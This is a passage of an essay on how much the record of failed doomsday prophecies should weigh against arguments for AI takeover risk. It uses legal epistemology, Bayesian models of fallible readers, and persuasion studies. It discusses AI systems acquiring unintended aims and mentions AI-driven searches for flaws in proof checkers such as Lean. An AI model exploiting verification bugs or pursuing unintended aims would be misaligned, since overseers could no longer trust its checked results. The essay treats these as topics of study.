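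Smith thinks sensitivity is the wrong test of whether a court can properly rely on evidence. Suppose a witness falsely blames the Blue Bus Company because she has a grudge against it. Her testimony is insensitive, but a court with no reason to doubt her can properly accept it. Statistical evidence, meanwhile, is sometimes sensitive. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a store during a riot, and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one. Suppose he is a looter who acted on impulse. If he had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, and there would be no evidence against him. It would still be wrong to convict him just because 99 of the 100 were thieves.

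Smith also objects that a court can't tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty. This is less of a problem for someone who dismisses warnings by class, since she can see without knowing anything about AI that the old prophecies would have failed whether or not AI is dangerous. It is a serious problem for someone who has read the argument, because she would already have to know a lot about the danger to tell whether her judgment of the argument would have been different if the danger had been different.

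Enoch and colleagues don't think sensitivity is worth much for its own sake. They ask whether we would choose for our children a legal system that convicts people only on the kind of evidence that can give knowledge, or one that has looser standards of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think we should choose the second, and that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper, renews this criticism. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants an accurate view of AI risk. If a base rate would make her estimate more accurate, she shouldn't ignore it just because a belief based on it would be insensitive.

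They defend the courts' reluctance on practical grounds instead, with an argument adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on statistics and 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers, they will convict him even if he buys one, so the law gives him no reason not to climb the fence.

This argument carries over to warnings quite well. If people dismiss everyone who predicts a catastrophe, a warner gains nothing by checking facts, stating premises that others can test or giving a probability of 15% when a scarier number would get more attention. A public that wants careful warnings therefore has a reason to read the arguments and treat careful ones better than careless ones, but this reason has no bearing on how likely a takeover is. Someone who reads carefully and also takes the record of past doomsayers into account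 still rewards good work, as long as a better argument changes her estimate more.

### Mistakes that would need an explanation

Smith proposes that evidence supports a belief in the right way only if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the belief to be false than for it to be true. He calls this normic support. If a witness says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company and it didn't, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied or hallucinated, or another company may have painted the Blue Bus logo on its bus. If the only evidence was that the company owned 90% of the buses, and the bus wasn't one of them, nothing need have gone wrong, because the other 10% belonged to someone else.

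A lottery works the same way. With 100 tickets, ticket 72 has a 99% chance of losing, but nobody would look for a special explanation if it won, since some ticket had to win. Smith therefore thinks a verdict of guilt needs normic support as well as a high probability, and he is inclined to say the same about ordinary belief. On this view, we can be confident that Joe is very likely a thief but aren't entitled to conclude that he is one.

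If one warning in a hundred is true, Christiano's could be that one, and the record of false warnings would need no special explanation, just as losing tickets need none when somebody wins a lottery. So the record alone wouldn't justify concluding that he is wrong.

The critic can point out that the end of human control over the world would be very strange and would need explaining. The bus case is different because buses are much alike, and there is nothing strange about an accident involving one company's bus instead of another's. But Christiano's four premises are meant to supply the explanation, and judging whether they succeed means assessing the argument. The critic also has to say what counts as normal when AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

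Smith's test also limits what believers can conclude. Christiano thinks there is a 15% chance of a takeover within three years. If none happens, that will need no special explanation, because he thought it the more likely outcome. His argument could be good without entitling anyone to conclude that a takeover is coming.

Under this test, the record still has a more modest use. Smith notes that some testimony starts out under suspicion, such as a defendant's testimony in his own defense, and that a witness who admits to hallucinating colors no longer gives normic support to a claim about the color of a bus. If the record of warners is bad enough, a warner's word alone might also fail to give normic support to his claim. Hearers would then have no reason to believe something just because he said it, but they still wouldn't have a reason to believe the opposite. Critics usually want the record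 to show much more than this, and losing that support matters less to people who have read the argument, since they don't depend on his word for its conclusion.

Even evidence that passes the test can leave a claim improbable. In a footnote, Smith considers testimony that could be wrong for many separate reasons. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 5% chance of applying. Any particular mistake would need explaining, but the chance that none has occurred is only about 36%. Similarly, each of Christiano's four premises can be likely while the chance that all of them hold is low.

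Other philosophers doubt that the test works even in court. The main difficulty is the cold hit, in which DNA from a crime scene matches someone in a database who has no other known connection with the crime. The match could be pure chance, so Smith's standard would block a conviction based on it alone. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA fails the test for this reason, virtually no other evidence used at trials can pass it. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support doesn't explain why we are reluctant to rely on bare statistics. If Di Bello is right, the argument for AI risk would probably fail the test along with the record of past doomsayers, so the test would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

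### Exceptions and individuals

Sarah Moss, whose book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) applies the theory of knowledge to racial profiling and legal proof, argues that when we form a belief about a person, we should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception to generalizations about their group. If most of the women in an office are assistants, a visitor who meets one of them should take seriously the possibility that she is the director. The statistic can't rule that out, so the visitor doesn't know that she is an assistant.

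A critic who follows this rule has to take seriously that Christiano may be an exception among warners. The obvious way to find out is to examine what might make him one, most of which is in his argument. The rule can't require this for every warning, because nobody has time to investigate everyone who predicts the end of the world. It is more reasonable to investigate when there is some sign of an exception, and with Christiano there are several, such as his expertise and the agreement of people like Hinton.

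The critic might try to avoid the rule by saying only that Christiano is *probably* wrong. Moss anticipates something like this, holding that degrees of belief, like full beliefs, can amount to knowledge or fall short of it. But her rule doesn't give the critic a different probability. A critic who has read nothing and knows only that 99 out of 100 such warnings fail can take seriously the possibility that Christiano's is the exception and still give it a probability of 1%.

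People who object to judgments based on a class often say that we should treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this means respecting a morally important property of people, which he explains in terms of their autonomy. On his view, we can still use generalizations, such as statistics about a group, as long as we don't ignore the person's agency.

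Reading someone's argument seems a good way of showing this respect, because an argument is something a person has worked out and chosen to put forward. A critic who only skims Christiano's lecture for signs that he is a crank has not paid attention to his reasoning. On Eidelson's account, the critic owes Christiano some attention to what he says, but once she has followed his argument and given it the weight she thinks it deserves, she can also use the record of other warners without disrespecting him.

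Some philosophers defend moral encroachment, the thesis that moral costs can also raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. In a well-known example, a woman at a club assumes that the black historian John Hope Franklin is a member of staff. Even if most of the black men there did work for the club, defenders of the thesis would say that she needed better evidence before believing it of him. Hirvelä distinguishes a moderate version, defended by Renée Bolinger among others, based on the actions a belief would license, from a radical version, defended by Rima Basu, in which the belief itself can be morally wrong. Georgi Gardiner replies that we can explain what is morally bad about such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, take a middle position, in which moral considerations can decide between attitudes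 only when the evidence permits more than one. The radical version gives Christiano some protection from critics who group him with cultists without reading him, but much less from critics who have read and answered his argument. The moderate version still applies to those critics, because wrongly dismissing a true warning could lead to deaths. But dismissing it after misjudging the argument would lead to just as many, so the thesis gives no special reason to avoid base rates. Moral stakes may also lower the standard, as *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* argues for certain racial generalizations. Someone worried about AI could then say that so terrible a danger needs less evidence, but by that reasoning the most frightening prophecies would need the least evidence.

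### Verdicts and probabilities

Most of these theories are about when a court may convict, when a person knows something or when one person may blame another. But someone who hears a warning about AI usually wants to know how likely a takeover is so that she can decide what to do about it. A theory of when she may conclude that there will be no takeover doesn't give her that probability.

Unlike a court, which has to find for one side or the other, the hearer can hedge. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster, she can support stricter rules for AI companies and still save for her retirement. She never has to declare Christiano right or wrong, so she can use a base rate without taking the step that Smith and Moss object to.

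Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify actions, such as avoiding the sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record. They add that using statistics may raise no suspicion at all in decisions about resources and precautions. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, agrees with them that epistemic reasons unrelated to accuracy don't neatly show that statistics are insufficient for holding someone legally responsible. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has even less reason to ignore statistics, because it isn't holding anyone responsible.

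Christiano's claim is also about the world, whereas a verdict against Joe is about Joe, and we wrong him if we base it on what other people did. The probability of an AI takeover is more like the probability of a flood, which a town can estimate from past floods without wronging anyone. It doesn't depend on what we owe Christiano. The moral objections apply better to what critics often add, such as that he is a crank or is trying to attract attention. Those claims are about him, and other people's failures are poor evidence for them.

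A lottery example from Thomson shows how much a critic can claim from a base rate. Bert has five of the 100 tickets. Alfred can rightly be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he shouldn't say "I know you are going to lose" and advise Bert to throw his tickets away. Even if Bert did lose, he would have a right to complain, because Alfred led him to think Alfred had inside information. How careful a speaker must be depends on what the listener stands to lose by relying on her. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the icebox needn't check first if the only risk is a wasted trip to the kitchen.

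A columnist who tells readers they can forget about AI risk because earlier prophecies failed does what Alfred did, with far more at stake. She could justifiably say that most such warnings have been wrong and that this one probably is too. But readers could already have worked that out from the record, and it leaves a chance of disaster that they may still want to act on. Someone who warns that catastrophe is certain makes the same mistake in the other direction, and readers who believe him could lose a lot.

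### Whether arguments are statistical too

This approach assumes that we can separate evidence about a class from evidence about a case, which is harder than it looks. Testimony from an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time is also statistical evidence, because about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as the Blue Bus Company's belong to someone else. Enoch and colleagues raise this problem at the start of their paper, and Smith quotes legal scholars who think all evidence is ultimately statistical.

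Smith answers that measuring testimony's error rate doesn't turn the testimony into bare statistics. A court once held the rental company Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. People cite this as a verdict based on statistics. Smith thinks the logo itself was evidence of who owned the truck, and that the logo would have needed explaining if the truck had belonged to someone else.

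The argument for AI risk relies heavily on generalizations from past cases. Nobody has observed the AI systems Christiano is worried about, so the evidence for the aims premise comes from how existing systems have responded to training. The timing premise relies on how companies usually behave when they fear a rival will get ahead. A reader who refused to treat facts about any class as evidence about a new case would have to reject these premises along with Mueller's list of false alarms.

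Thomson's test is more useful here than a ban on all statistics, because it allows some of them. In her example, an employer's workforce has a very different racial makeup from the local population. Those figures suggest an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer turned down a particular applicant, so they are individualized evidence in his case. Similarly, facts about how training has shaped today's AI systems are relevant to later ones if developers train those in the same way. By contrast, a prophet who misread scripture made an error whose cause plays no part in Christiano's reasoning.

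The two kinds of evidence therefore differ in degree. The most relevant past warnings are those that failed for a reason that could also apply to the new one, though this doesn't remove the reference class problem. For example, if experts who saw a few months of very rapid progress in their own field had usually overestimated how long it would last, Christiano's forecast of automated AI research might contain the same mistake. Even a reader who knew his argument thoroughly could learn something from that record.

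## How much of a base rate survives reading, with numbers

How much the record of past doomsayers should still matter to a reader depends on how reliably she can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. If we put numbers on that reliability, we can calculate how much her probabilities for two warnings should still differ when she finds both convincing but they come from classes with different records. But people use "the base rate" for at least three rates, and reading affects each differently.

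### Three rates with one name

- The soundness rate is how often people in the warner's class argue soundly.
- The event rate is how often events of the predicted kind happen.
- The reader's error rate is how often arguments that convinced readers like this one proved wrong.

An argument counts as sound here if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the warner says. Logicians require the premises to guarantee the conclusion, but hardly any argument about the future would meet that standard.

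The soundness rate helps a hearer guess whether a particular argument is sound. Someone who already knew that Christiano's argument was sound would not need the rate.

The event rate still matters when an argument is sound. Suppose a ski guide finds a weak layer in the snow and correctly says that it multiplies the odds of an avalanche by 20. If one slope in 200 slides on a day like this, the probability rises to about 9%, and if one in 20 does, it rises to about 51%. The guide's argument is equally sound in both cases. If she has already included the event rate in her own estimate, the skiers shouldn't count it again, but her estimate still depends on it. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so people have to use the event rate from a wider class, such as how often a new technology has led to a disaster on that scale.

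Scott Alexander discovered his own error rate as a reader when he read cranks on ancient history. He also mentions someone who complained that doctors ignore the latest medical studies, and almost immediately added that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If that many are wrong, doctors who change their treatments after every persuasive study will often make a mistake.

This error rate would also be irrelevant to someone who had been correctly told whether an argument was sound. But a reader has only her own judgment, and the error rate is evidence of how reliable that judgment is. If she ignores the rate because she thinks the argument is sound, she is relying on the judgment in question, like Christensen's puzzle-solver after the news about the drug. So only the soundness rate can become irrelevant in the way that *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes, and only for someone who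 knows whether the argument is sound.

### A reader who can be wrong

A small model shows what happens to everybody else. It uses four letters, which have nothing to do with the A, B and C in Reichenbach's conditions:

- C is the class the warner belongs to.
- A means that the argument is sound.
- V means that the reader judges it to be sound.
- H means that the warning is right.

The class matters in this model only because it affects how likely the argument is to be sound. A therefore screens off C from H:

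P(H | A and C) = P(H | A)

But the reader can't observe A. She observes only her own verdict, V, and for V the same equation fails:

P(H | V and C) ≠ P(H | V)

Suppose that 1% of the arguments in one class are sound and 10% in another. When an argument is sound, the warning is right 90% of the time. When it is unsound, the warning is still right 2% of the time, since people can predict a disaster for bad reasons and have it happen anyway. The reader accepts 90% of sound arguments and 9% of unsound ones, so her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 10. If she read 10,000 arguments from each class, she would get these results:

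| | 1% class | 10% class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound arguments | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound arguments that convince her | 90 | 900 |
| Unsound arguments that convince her | 891 | 810 |
| Share of the convincing arguments that are sound | 9% | 53% |

She is equally good at judging both classes. But the 1% class contains so many unsound arguments that the few she wrongly accepts greatly outnumber the sound ones. To get the probability that a warning is right, we combine the two ways in which it could be:

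P(H | V and C) = 0.9 × P(A | V and C) + 0.02 × P(not A | V and C)

This gives about 10% for a convincing warning from the 1% class and 48% for one from the 10% class. The next table repeats the calculation for worse and better readers. A ratio of 1 describes someone who can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones at all, so reading doesn't change her figures.

| Likelihood ratio of the verdict | 1% class | 10% class | Gap in percentage points |
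| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 8 |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | 38 |
| 100 | 46% | 83% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 89% | 7 |

A good enough reader should take even a warning from the 1% class very seriously, but reading initially makes the record matter more. The gap between the two probabilities grows from 8 points to 38, and it is widest at a ratio of about 30, where they are 22% and 70%.

A verdict multiplies the odds of soundness by the same number in both classes. The odds start at 1:99 in the 1% class and 1:9 in the 10% class, so they are eleven times as high in the 10% class. After a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 10, they are 10:99 and 10:9, and the difference remains elevenfold however good the reader is. The gap in probability closes only because an elevenfold difference in odds matters little once both arguments are almost certainly sound. To bring that gap below one percentage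 point, the reader would need a ratio of about 8,900.

The gap also nearly closes when the reader rejects the argument. For the reader with a ratio of 10, the chance that the warning is right then falls to about 2% in one class and 3% in the other. The record therefore matters mostly to people the argument has convinced, and they are also the most likely to say they no longer need it.

### What could change these figures

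The model assumes that the reader judges both classes equally well, but she may judge either one better than the other. Suppose the 1% class is full of skilled persuaders and she accepts 30% of their unsound arguments. Her verdict then has a ratio of only 3, and a convincing warning from that class has about a 5% chance of being right, compared with 48% in the 10% class.

Suppose instead that most of the unsound arguments in the 1% class are easy to see through because they rest on scripture or numerology. If she accepts only 0.9% of the unsound arguments, her ratio for that class is 100 and the probability is 46%. This nearly closes the gap with the 10% class, although the record of failures is as bad as before. That is a good reason to give little weight to a long list of prophets the reader would never have believed.

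Reading an argument can also change which class a reader puts the warning in. Someone who knows only that Christiano predicts a catastrophe might start with the 1% class. Once she sees that he argues from the behavior of AI systems that people can test, she may have reason to move his warning to the 10% class, even before deciding whether he is right.

She may also be unsure which of the two classes the argument belongs to. If she thinks they are equally likely, the warning has about a 7% chance of being right before she reads the argument. If the argument convinces her and her ratio is 10, the chance rises to 34%. This is higher than the simple average of 10% and 48% because convincing arguments are more common in the class with the 10% base rate. Being convinced therefore also raises the chance that the argument came from that class, from 50% to about 64%.

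Christiano put the risk of a takeover within three years at 15%, so for his warning, the chance of a takeover if the argument is sound should be 15% instead of 90%. If we keep 2% as the chance when the argument is unsound, a reader with a ratio of 10 should end at about 3% if she starts from the 1% class and 9% if she starts from the 10% class. With a ratio of 100, the figures are 9% and 14%. The gaps between the two classes are much smaller in percentage points than they were with 90%, but the difference between 3% and 9% is still large for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

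### A second reader

Asking a second reader is one way to improve on a fallible verdict. Suppose she also has a ratio of 10 and judges independently, meaning that once we know whether the argument is sound, her verdict doesn't depend on the first reader's. If both find it sound, the ratios multiply to 100, and the probabilities rise from 10% and 48% to 46% and 83%. If she only repeats what the first reader told her, like the follower in Goldman's example, the probabilities stay at 10% and 48%.

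Most second readers fall in between. They read the argument, but they share teachers or assumptions with the first reader, so they miss some of the same flaws. Suppose the second reader accepts 90% of the sound arguments that convinced the first reader and 50% of the unsound ones. Her agreement then has a ratio of 1.8, which brings the combined ratio to 18 and the probabilities to about 16% and 61%, well below what two independent readers would justify.

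Mistakes can also spread from one argument to another. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, then withdrew three of them within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The error counts once in an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, but three times in an estimate of how many of its papers are wrong.

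### When the hearer learns only about the successes

A verdict is also weaker evidence if somebody selected it. Suppose a publisher sends a book about a coming disaster to ten reviewers, each of whom accepts 90% of sound arguments and 9% of unsound ones. The publisher then prints a comment from one reviewer who was convinced, without mentioning the other nine.

If the argument is sound, at least one reviewer is almost certain to accept it. If it is unsound, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.91^10, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is about 61%. Learning only that somebody was convinced therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6. If the publisher had chosen one reviewer in advance and committed to printing her verdict either way, her acceptance would have had a ratio of 10.

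With a ratio of 1.6, the warning has about a 3% chance of being right in the 1% class and 16% in the 10% class, barely more than before. If the hearer learned that the other nine reviewers had rejected the argument, she should conclude that it is almost certainly unsound.

The same thing happens without any publisher. People often first hear of the argument for AI risk from a friend whom it convinced, and they don't hear from the many others who read it and were unmoved. Stories of skeptics who studied the argument and stopped worrying spread the same way. In both cases the hearer needs to know roughly how many people read the argument and how many of them it convinced.

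### How a possible flaw limits an argument

In the model, no verdict can bring the probability below 2% or above 90%, because those are the chances when the argument is certainly unsound or certainly sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientists' estimates of very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the scientists' argument is sound, then:

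P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, a thousand times the report's figure. Refining that figure to one in a trillion by the same argument would hardly change the overall probability.

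Ord and colleagues collect figures on how often serious work contains errors:

| What researchers examined | How often they found a problem |
| --- | --- |
| Papers in a large biomedical database | Journals had retracted 6.3 in 100,000 |
| The same papers, if every journal were as closely watched as the best | An estimated 0.1% to 1% would be retracted |
| Statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% had errors |
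| Drug doses in hospitals | About 1% to 2% were wrong |

Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying, and such errors needn't overturn a paper's conclusion. Retractions are a better sign of serious trouble, but they don't count flaws that nobody has noticed. Ord and colleagues therefore treat the retraction rate as a minimum, and think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a rather optimistic estimate.

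Longer arguments have more places for a mistake. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated that the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times their estimate. If each step had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one would be about 26%, and a 1% error rate would still be very good for an informal argument about the future.

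The safety case for this collider had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions have not destroyed the Earth. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that only survivors can observe this, just as only survivors can count failed warnings of extinction. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't made the reassuring conclusion false. This is why P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

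*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at a conference of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. To believe that a disaster was so unlikely, a person would have to be confident to forty decimal places that no danger had been missed because of a flaw in the argument.

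Independent arguments help the way independent readers do. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings use this method to show that black holes from the collider would be harmless. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be more dangerous than the ones cosmic rays make, and current physics suggests they couldn't. If both arguments failed, any black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

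For AI risk, the formula limits how confident people on either side can be. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If one of them thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the case for safety, she can keep that estimate only if she thinks the risk would be at most 1.2% even if the case is flawed. On the other side, someone may have an argument that makes doom 99.9% certain. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of doom if it is, the overall probability of doom is about 90%.

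Small doubts about an argument hardly change a mid-range estimate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that might go from 10% to 10.001%. But few people have doubts that small about the argument for AI risk. If a hearer thinks there is an even chance that Christiano's argument is unsound, and keeps the 2% from earlier for that case, his estimate falls from 15% to 8.5%.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that this reasoning applies to their own paper, but calculate that it makes little difference. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, an estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

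### Machine-checked proof as the limiting case

A theorem with a machine-checked proof comes closest to making its author's record irrelevant. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion, so the 90% in the model becomes 100%, and the software that checks the proof almost never accepts an invalid one. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a widely used program for writing and checking such proofs.

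The manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 include a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. Most experts take NP-hard to mean that no fast method exists. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof. It had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but she could not read the paper without help from AI. She told him it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, with irrelevant citations and a bizarre construction at its center.

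A mathematician who received such a paper from a stranger would have good reason to throw it away. Suppose that only one such paper in 10,000 is right, and that Lean accepts every valid formal proof and one in a million invalid ones. After Lean accepts the proof, the probability that it is valid is about 99%. If one paper in ten had been right, the probability would be about 99.999%. A thousandfold difference in the record changes the answer by only about one percentage point. The record matters so little here because Lean's check is very reliable, and nobody has to understand the argument to use it. Someone can read an argument at length and still have no check that reliable.

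Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, though, so a person still has to check that this statement is the theorem the paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the example is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper aims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise.

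The base rate therefore matters again at the one step people must do themselves, which is checking that the code states the paper's theorem. Someone who knows only that a paper from this collection comes with Lean code should put the chance that the code states its main theorem at about 87%. Anyone who can read Lean can improve on that estimate by reading the code. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* for another of OpenAI's results, on how fast an algorithm can solve certain logic problems. He found that the formal statement was correct, but for a weaker bound than the one in the paper.

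The check also doesn't cover the version written for people. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A formal proof can establish its theorem without the prose, but a reader who worked through the prose and found it convincing can't treat the Lean check as confirmation of her judgment.

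Finally, the software can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that verifies proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug. A second checker, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of its design from the official kernel and shared the bug, so its agreement would have added no evidence that the proof was valid. A third, nanoda, did make the missing check, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited.

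Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error of this sort that the main checker had missed. He compares such checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that won't start when the main car breaks down. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof needed a separate bug in each of two programs, which is much harder to arrange than one bug. He is right by the same arithmetic that applies to independent readers, provided that the bugs are independent and nobody is searching for proofs that exploit both.

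An AI system can carry out that kind of search. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million, and a system submits a million independent invalid attempts and shows people only what passes. The chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, so the ratio falls from a million to about 1.6, as it did with the ten reviewers. Real bugs don't occur at random like this, but the calculation shows why developers have to keep improving the checkers as AI systems get better at finding their flaws. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One has a proof of its own consistency, and another is a translation of it into a different programming language, so a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

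Lean could also quickly check whether Christiano's conclusion follows from his four premises, but a reader who doubted that training gives AI systems unintended aims would still doubt it.

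## How well people tell sound arguments from persuasive ones

Nobody can directly measure how much more often readers accept sound arguments about AI risk than unsound ones, because people still disagree about which arguments are sound. But psychologists have run experiments on easier subjects, such as university exams and news stories, and a few researchers have tracked people's estimates as they read or heard the case for AI risk.

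### When people follow the argument

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listen to a recording. It proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things:

- Half the students read that the change might come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years, long after they had left.
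- Half learned that the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school.
- Half heard strong arguments, such as figures showing that the exams had reversed a fall in test scores elsewhere. The others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

Both recordings contained eight arguments and were equally long, so students could not judge them by number of arguments or length. The table shows the students' average agreement with the proposal on a standardized scale. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

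| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to take the exam responded to the arguments and hardly cared who had made them, while those who would never have to take it mostly went by the source. This suggests that how people respond to AI risk arguments depends on how soon they think AI could affect them. Someone who expects powerful AI in a century has little reason to work through Christiano's four premises and is more likely to react to who he is.

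The students with something at stake behaved much as Yudkowsky's principle recommends. But the researchers had classed an argument as strong if it made other students think favorable thoughts in a pretest, and as weak if it made them think of objections, so a clever but unsound argument would have counted as strong. The experiment therefore shows that involved listeners respond to arguments that people like them find convincing, but not that they can tell whether those arguments are sound.

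The students also rated the speaker as more qualified after strong arguments (7.6 on an 11-point scale) than after weak ones (4.9). Telling them that the proposal came from the commission rather than the school class made less difference (6.8 versus 5.7). Someone impressed by Christiano's argument may likewise come to see him as more of an expert. If she then treats his expertise as a further reason to believe him, she counts the argument twice.

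### How a doubtful source limits a strong message

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use Bayes' rule to work out how the content of a message and the reliability of its source should combine. In their model the hearer doesn't see the evidence for a hypothesis H. She gets only a report of it, from a source that may or may not be reliable. The probability of getting that report if H is true is:

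P(report | H) = P(report | H and reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H and unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the probability of the report if H is false.

Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hearer who initially gives a hypothesis, H, a 50% chance of being true and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable. Suppose an unreliable source gives the report half the time, whether or not H is true, while a reliable source gives it 99% of the time if H is true and 1% of the time if H is false. The probability of hearing the report is then 0.794 if H is true and 0.206 if H is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which should raise the hearer's confidence in H to 79%. The same report from a source she fully trusted would raise it to 99%. If the reported evidence were completely decisive, the doubtful source could still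 raise it only to 80%.

A bad record can limit how far someone's warnings convince people, however impressive the evidence he describes, but only for claims they have to take on his word.

To test whether people reason roughly this way, Hahn and colleagues gave four short dialogues to 97 sixth-form students (in their last two years of school) in South Wales. In one dialogue, Dave tells a friend that a new drug is safe because one experiment, or fifty in other versions, found no side effects. His source is either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address called "excitingnews". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the friend should be.

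The students' ratings were higher when the evidence was fifty experiments rather than one, and when the source was *Science* rather than the email. The two effects interacted, so fifty experiments in *Science* received an especially high rating. This is the pattern to expect if people multiply the strength of the evidence by the reliability of the source instead of adding a fixed bonus for a good source. The study doesn't show that the students gave either factor the right weight, since the stories had no true answer to compare their ratings with.

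The second study asked 120 undergraduates at Cardiff University about their own beliefs. They rated how likely an energy drink called Fizz was to give them energy, read a message about it, and rated it again. The message came either from an independent consumer watchdog or from the "excitingnews" email, and there were three versions:

- The strong version gave figures, including that a new ingredient called Z-156 made athletes 6% faster over 200 meters.
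- The weak version quoted praise from a tennis player and a football team.
- The very weak version talked about the tingle of the bubbles and how energetic the name sounded.

The source made a statistically significant difference only for the weak version, which changed more minds when it came from the watchdog. The strong version was about as persuasive in a spam email as from the watchdog. With only 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

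The source seemed to matter little once the argument was strong enough, but this supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to, because the students had no way to check the figures. The researchers had made up the drink, and a spammer can invent a 6% improvement as easily as a compliment from a tennis player. Specific numbers made the message more convincing without giving the students any better reason to trust it.

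The ratings may also have had a ceiling, since even the strong message from the watchdog got an average of only 7.6 out of 10 from the students. Hahn and colleagues mention that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, though they had seen more extreme ratings in similar studies.

### When the message lowers trust in the speaker

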